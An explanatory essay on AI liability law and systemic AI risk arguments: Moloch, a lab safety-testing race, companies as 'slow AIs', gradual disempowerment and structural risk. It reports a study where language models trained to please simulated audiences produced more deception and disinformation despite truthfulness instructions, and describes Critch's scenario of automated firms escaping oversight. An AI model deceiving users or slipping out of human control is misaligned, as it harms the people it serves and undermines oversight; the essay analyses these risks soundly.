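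Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't defend themselves by saying that the AI caused it autonomously. They can still dispute that the AI caused the harm, argue that they couldn't have foreseen it, or point to the fault of other people. A company therefore can't avoid liability by arguing that its chatbot is responsible for its own answers, but it can still argue that the customer should have clicked on the link.

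Other rules decide who pays when several people are at fault. Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for those who carelessly deploy or use generative AI, which would let the victim collect everything he is owed from whichever of them has money. After P033's second answer, the author could then get $75,000 from the company even if the editor were bankrupt, but he would still lose the $15,000 that leaked to him. The European Union's new product liability rules, which cover software, also allow joint and several liability and don't require the victim to prove that the maker was careless. They apply to products released from 9 December 2026.

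In May 2026, Colorado enacted a law to replace its earlier AI Act. In lawsuits under the state's anti-discrimination law over important decisions that an automated system materially influenced, the new law divides fault between the system's developer and the organisation that deployed it, according to how far each was to blame. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. It won't help a Denver novelist whose book leaks through a chatbot, because his complaint isn't about discrimination. He will have to rely on the ordinary law of negligence, and jurors may decide that he should have sent a view-only link.

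## Personified systems in arguments about AI risk

Many arguments about AI risk concern outcomes like an arms race, where every government may have made a defensible choice and all of them are worse off. Fault is harder to assign here than for a leaked novel, where a jury can divide it among the author, the editor and the company according to what each did. People who make these arguments often give the system a name and treat it as the culprit.

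### Moloch

In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander uses "Moloch", the name of an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, for outcomes that competition produces and nobody wants. He took the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. In one of his fourteen cases, fishermen pollute the lake they share because a filter costs its owner money and mostly benefits the others.

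He also imagines a country with two rules. Everybody must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everybody must help to kill anyone who breaks either rule. All the citizens hate the rules, but each obeys because she expects the others to enforce them.

Alexander knows that no demon is at work. He defends the image by arguing that picturing the system as an agent shows how far it is from being one, and this defence is better than it sounds. A dictator who had ordered the shocks could end them. A reader who looks for the dictator and finds nobody has to ask what each citizen expects the others to do, and those expectations keep the shocks going.

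The image of Moloch is less helpful as an explanation. Later in the essay, Alexander writes that Moloch sets business practices and nobody else has any choice. That is true only of a business so close to bankruptcy that any extra spending would close it.

In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that people who despair in this way assume something close to perfect competition. His follow-up, *Perfect Competition*, describes a market where many sellers offer an identical product to fully informed buyers, and firms enter and leave freely. The price then falls to the cost of making one more unit, so an owner who spends anything on kindness goes out of business. Real markets seldom come close to this, and in his view even farmers' markets, a favourite textbook example, are highly imperfect.

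Alexander imagined coffee growers adopting a pesticide that raises yields but makes unsuspecting customers ill. Mowshowitz answers that, in practice, poison doesn't keep turning up in coffee. He credits such good outcomes to Elua, Alexander's god of kindness and art, but Elua needs as much explaining as Moloch does. In the early 1850s the physician Arthur Hill Hassall examined groceries from London shops and found chicory in most of the ground coffee and red lead in cayenne pepper. *The Lancet* printed the shopkeepers' names, and Parliament passed laws against adulteration in 1860 and 1875. Sellers had adulterated food because of competition, and the practice became unprofitable only after a doctor, an editor and legislators intervened.

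AI companies aren't in perfect competition, since there are few of them and their products differ. They may be closer to what Mowshowitz calls super-perfect competition, in which firms have paid so much to enter a market that they can't leave without a heavy loss. He gives the example of ride-hailing, where companies accepted losses because each hoped to dominate later. He also warns that people who expect ruthless competition help to create it. He concedes that his optimism is about the present and wouldn't hold against an extremely powerful AI system.

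Researchers have since used the name Moloch for an experiment on language models. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* discusses the work of Batu El and James Zou (2025), who trained models to win over simulated audiences. In a sales task, a 6.3% rise in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing. In an election task, a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. Real customers may be harder to fool than simulated ones. The result can also be explained without Moloch, because El and Zou chose what to reward and could have deducted points for lying.

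### A race between two laboratories

Suppose that two laboratories, North and South, are about to release rival AI models. Each can spend six months testing its model for dangerous behaviour or skip the tests. The market is worth $10 billion. The laboratories split it equally if they release together, but one that skips the tests while the other does them gets there first and takes $8 billion. Each untested release also brings a risk of an accident that would scare customers away from both laboratories, at an expected cost of $2 billion to each. Their profits, in billions of dollars, are:

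| | South tests | South skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| **North tests** | North 5, South 5 | North 0, South 6 |
| **North skips the tests** | North 6, South 0 | North 1, South 1 |

If *p* is the probability that South tests, North can expect

- 5*p* from testing;
- 6*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 5*p* + 1 from skipping.

North earns $1 billion more by skipping the tests, whatever South does. South reasons the same way, so both skip the tests and earn $1 billion each, when they could have earned $5 billion each if both had tested. "Moloch made them race" seems a fair summary.

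Now change one payoff. Suppose that officials cancel $2 billion of government contracts with a laboratory that skips the tests when its rival has done them, but don't punish a laboratory for doing what everybody does. The lone racer's profit falls from $6 billion to $4 billion, and skipping is now worth

4*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 1.

Testing pays better whenever *p* is above one half. The laboratories may still race, but only if each thinks the other probably will. A promise to test, confirmed by inspectors, could be enough to stop them. In the original game, a promise would achieve nothing without a penalty, because each laboratory would gain by breaking it. A fine of more than $1 billion for every untested release would work there, even if the laboratories didn't trust each other.

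An outside observer could see the same race in both games and blame Moloch for both. Calling the cause Moloch obscures whether the laboratories need reassurance that their rivals will also hold back or a fine for racing.

It also hides how much the laboratories' choices depend on what they expect from later releases. If they release a new model every year, North gains $1 billion by skipping the tests once, but loses $4 billion in every later year if South responds by never testing again. Cooperation is worthwhile as long as North values next year's profits at 20% or more of this year's and each laboratory can see what the other did. Cooperation breaks down if both believe that the next release will settle the race for good. Executives who tell one another that the winner will take everything can therefore start a race that the profits alone wouldn't have caused.

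The table includes only the laboratories' own money, so the calculation would be the same even if an accident cost the public far more than it cost either company. "Nobody wants this" can also be misleading because two companies may be fairly content with a risk that falls mostly on other people.

### Companies as "slow AIs"

Some writers compare a whole company or market to an AI system. In his talk *Dude, you broke the future!*, given in Leipzig in December 2017, the science-fiction writer Charles Stross called companies "slow AIs". Boing Boing (2017) summarised the term as meaning machines that people have built to pursue one kind of growth above every moral consideration.

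Ted Chiang, another science-fiction writer, made a similar comparison the same month in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017). He started from Elon Musk's story of an AI system that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang thought this described a technology start-up fairly well. Such an AI lacks what he called insight, the ability to step back and ask whether what one is doing is a good idea. The people who run companies have that ability, he wrote, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. He concluded that technologists who fear superintelligence have imagined "a devil in their own image", and that people should worry instead about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon.

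Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, accepted much of the comparison. He noted that Facebook's staff know people value friendships away from the screen, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. He objected to Chiang's conclusion, however, arguing that fusion power plants would resemble stars in important ways, yet nobody takes that as evidence that engineers will never build one. He also denied that the fear of superintelligent AI came from billionaires defending their own habits. He traced it to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and said that Silicon Valley took it up later.

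Alexander is right about the logic, but Chiang's complaint about companies is still valid. If a company full of people who know better can do harm anyway, giving it very capable software is a reason to worry more about both the company and the software.

How closely companies resemble AI systems depends on what someone wants to predict. Both can pursue a measurable target past the point where a company's own staff would like to stop, but their abilities are less alike. AISafety.info uses Bostrom's distinction between superintelligence based on greater speed, greater numbers working together, and better thinking. Companies come close only to the second, collective kind. They can design every part of a smartphone because thousands of people can each take a piece. But no number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not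 have come up with general relativity.

A company also has to act through people, who can refuse an order, leak a document or go on strike. Software can't yet be relied on to do any of these, and many of its owners would consider it a fault if it did. Markets are an even weaker analogy for AI, because most don't behave as though they had one goal.

In a 2023 article for *The Economist*, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi compared language models with markets and bureaucracies, which they described as older monsters that people have lived among for two centuries. Their monster was the shoggoth, a shapeless creature from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories that some AI researchers use to depict language models. In *Kevin Roose's Shoggoth*, Farrell explains that markets resemble language models partly because a price condenses countless decisions to buy and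 sell, much as a model's weights condense an enormous amount of writing, and both leave out most of the detail. Bureaucracies do something similar when a benefits form reduces a person's life to a few boxes.

This is a useful warning to anyone who relies on the summary, but a language model with tools and a task can act by itself, while a price can't. Farrell thinks that language models can't act on motives of their own. He borrows the anthropologist Scott Atran's explanation for why people believe they can, which is that human brains detect agents so readily that they find gods behind storms and intentions behind markets. This doesn't refute people who expect AI systems to pursue goals, though Farrell suggests that it is plausibly devastating for them. People who see agents too readily can still be right about a particular case, just as a smoke alarm that goes off for burnt toast also goes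 off for a real fire. Researchers can test an AI system by changing what its actions lead to and seeing whether it then acts differently.

### Gradual disempowerment

Companies' need for people is central to the most developed argument about risk from whole systems. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power. They call an economy, a culture or a state "aligned" to the extent that it gives people what they want, and fear that AI will leave all three misaligned.

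People influence these systems on purpose when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think people have a less visible but more important influence because these systems have never run without human work. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

The mechanism can be explained without calling the economy misaligned. A coffee roaster pays her staff because she can't roast without them. They spend their wages, so other businesses can profit by making what they like. If software takes over the roasting, the accounts and the deliveries, that money goes to the roaster and her software suppliers instead, and other businesses start to cater to them. If the roaster kept her staff while her competitors automated, she might have to charge more and lose her customers. Later,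 if managers let software choose investments and suppliers because it chooses faster, fewer purchases will depend on what any person wants.

People may lose influence before software works alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that workers will first compete against teams made up of people and AI assistants. If an advertising team sends out whatever its assistant drafts, and wins business because the team is quick, the advertisements may no longer reflect the values of anyone on the team.

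Governments also depend on people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, so ministers who ignored everyone would eventually run out of money or soldiers. If most revenue came from a few AI companies and software did the officials' work, ministers could ignore voters much more easily. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on the use of AI, compares this with states that depend on oil revenue and says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose rulers spend a good deal of oil money on public services and jobs, though citizens have little say in how. Norway also has a great deal of oil, but it was a democracy before it found oil and remains one, so an established parliament may still constrain rulers who don't need taxpayers.

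The argument about culture is the hardest to restate. Kulveit and colleagues treat songs, beliefs and customs as variants that compete to spread. In the past, a harmful belief could do only limited damage, because a community it ruined could no longer pass it on. AI systems could keep such a belief going without human believers. Their small early example is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney because they found it entertaining, journalists wrote about them, and the texts went into the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out a similar character in another company's model.

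These plain versions lose little except brevity and the reminder that other roasters and ministers would face the same pressures. They also make a gap in the argument easier to see. In "the economy stops serving humans", humans are one group, but the roaster gains while her staff lose. It is easier to show that most people would lose influence than to show that the owners would lose it too.

Some writers describe AI risk almost entirely through abstractions. *Memetic Capture* (2026), for example, claims that "misaligned culture produces misaligned politics", which leads to misaligned regulation, then faster adoption of AI, and then worse culture. In terms of people, the chain might start when users see more posts in favour of automation and some of them vote for candidates who promise fewer rules. Those candidates win and repeal a safety law, and companies then sell systems that recommend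 more such posts. Each step needs its own evidence, and any of them could fail. *Memetic Capture* also says that recommender systems have already shifted election results. The experiment on X described earlier found that ranking changed users' opinions on current issues, but it didn't measure an effect on any election.

### Owners, kings and strikers

Critics have focused on the owners of AI systems. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks the convincing versions of the story need either AI systems that disobey or a small group that ends up with the power. He guesses that other versions are about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe of either kind. If AI systems do what their owners want, shareholders can tell them to stop any activity that leaves the shareholders worse off. Davidson adds that handing decisions to AI might be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent,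 and that refusing could be a grave mistake.

One answer is that control can become a formality. British officials collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has no say in what the taxes are. An owner who can't follow what her company does may likewise sign whatever her software puts in front of her. If she insists on checking everything, a faster competitor may take her customers. Critics can use the royal comparison too, though, because English kings noticed they were losing power. Charles I fought a war over it and was beheaded, and James II fled. If owners see that they are losing control, they too may fight to keep it.

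Their success would depend partly on how well they could understand what their systems were doing. The Davidson objection rests on the assumption that honest AI advisers would tell them, which would help a great deal but wouldn't by itself remove the competitor.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) instead complains that gradual scenarios leave out conflict. Kulveit and colleagues describe many kinds of feedback that worsen the loss of influence, but he finds none in their account that would slow it. People who lose their jobs may organise, and people whose livelihoods depend on AI companies may organise against them. He also doubts that the result would be the same everywhere, because Europe, China and the United States have such different institutions.

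Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make it harder for people to organise. Jedlička's own examples also show how much resistance depends on employers needing the people who resist. In 2023 Hollywood's writers went on strike for 148 days and won limits on the studios' use of AI, when the studios couldn't make their programmes without them. Employers had less need of the Luddites, who broke textile machines between 1811 and 1816, and the government sent soldiers against them. Jedlička is right that any forecast should include strikes and elections. But if software can do the strikers' work, they will have to rely more on votes and the law, so it matters whether they secure political and legal protections while employers still need them.

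### Risks without a villain

A risk can come from a situation even when every machine works and nobody means any harm. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe named this *structural risk* in a 2019 article for Lawfare. They thought that people who sort AI risks into accidents and misuse look only at the last step before the harm. After an avalanche, asking why the slope was so steep may be more useful than asking who set off the snow.

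One of their examples concerns nuclear weapons. Countries keep some of their missiles on submarines and lorries so that an enemy can't destroy them all in a surprise attack. If AI makes it much easier to find these missiles in satellite and sensor data, a government that fears losing them in a crisis has a reason to fire first, and its enemy, knowing this, has a reason to fire even earlier. This can happen even if the software works correctly and neither government wants a war. Making the software more reliable would increase the danger, but an agreement not to track one another's submarines might reduce it.

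*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes companies replacing human managers with AI because keeping them would put the companies at an immediate economic disadvantage. Nobody intends to surrender authority, but over time people lose the skills they would need to take the work back.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, gave the most general account in a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. He described *robust agent-agnostic processes*, which are robust because they continue if one participant drops out, and agent-agnostic because they produce much the same result whoever fills each role. In his main story, companies automate their management and begin trading mostly with one another. Each grows by making machinery and materials for the rest. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and by the time people agree that it has to stop, they depend on the companies for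 basic goods. Eventually the companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch concluded that making each AI system obey its owner may not be enough, and that researchers should also study the rules under which these systems deal with one another. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, replied that the story seems to require disobedient systems, because if everyone had an AI adviser that really served them, the advisers would warn them long before the oxygen ran out and help them agree on a remedy.

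Each of them is partly right, as the race between North and South shows. Both laboratories could understand the table and still skip the tests, so a warning alone wouldn't have saved them. An honest adviser would have told North that it would do better by skipping them. But it might also have proposed inspections and drafted a treaty with South's adviser, and easy, trustworthy negotiation could make the first game more like the second. Christiano's reply is persuasive where advisers can make agreements that people will keep, and less so where neither side can check on the other.

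Critch's argument is also stronger with many participants. If one of a thousand insurance companies refuses to automate, its customers can go to the others, and the industry changes very little. But there are only a handful of advanced AI laboratories, so one director who insists on testing could make a real difference, for instance by giving regulators a standard to hold the others to. The few people whose choices do matter shouldn't be able to use an account without a villain as an excuse.

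### Rewriting "capital wants AI to replace workers"

People often say that capital wants AI to replace workers. Taken literally, this means that pension funds, founders, banks and small savers all want the same thing, though some of them are workers too. If the claim is about an insurance company with 200 claims handlers, a plainer version would start with the people who can affect what happens to those handlers.

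| Who | What they can do | What they stand to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| Operations director | Keep the handlers, give them software or replace them | A bonus for lowering the cost of each claim |
| Chief executive | Announce job cuts now or wait | Pay that rises with the share price |
| Fund managers | Hold the company's shares or sell them | Clients, who leave if returns are poor |
| Software supplier | Charge little now or a lot | Customers now, profits later |
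| Claims handlers | Bargain, retrain or leave | Their wages |
| Legislators | Tax wages, software, both or neither | Revenue and votes |

An interviewee in Salon (2026) explains that investors value a share by the earnings they expect, so they mark it down steeply when a company stops growing. A chief executive who can't find new customers can therefore have a strong incentive to convince investors that AI will bring growth. In a passage that NAB Amplify quotes, Chiang compares AI with the consulting firm McKinsey, which he says helped to make mass layoffs a normal way to raise share prices and executives' pay.

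Suppose the operations director is deciding whether to replace 200 handlers with software. Each handler earns $50,000, and the employer pays another $3,825 in American payroll taxes, for a total of $53,825. Software that does the same work costs $52,000 per handler, so replacing all 200 would save $365,000 a year, even though the software costs more than their wages. If legislators removed the tax on wages, or put an equal one on software, keeping the handlers would be $400,000 a year cheaper. The shareholders want higher profits in both cases, so what they want can't explain why the handlers lose their jobs in one and keep them in the other.

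The outcome then depends on feedback. If the company uses its savings to cut premiums, rivals lose customers and their directors have to make the same calculation. Young people stop training as claims handlers, so experienced ones become scarce and expensive, which gives the remaining insurers another reason to switch. Other effects discourage the switch. The software may refuse valid claims, and customers may leave or sue. The supplier may raise its price once the insurer has nobody left who can do the work, and competitors who notice may keep their staff.

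The sentence might become: "Insurers are replacing claims handlers because software costs slightly less than a handler once payroll tax is included, rivals have cut their premiums, and executives' pay rises with the share price." This is longer, and it could be wrong. A handler could check whether rivals have cut their premiums and what the software costs. Replacing the director wouldn't help her much, as the slogan implies, because the next one would have the same figures. But if the tax is what makes the software cheaper, her union would do well to talk to legislators as well as to the director.
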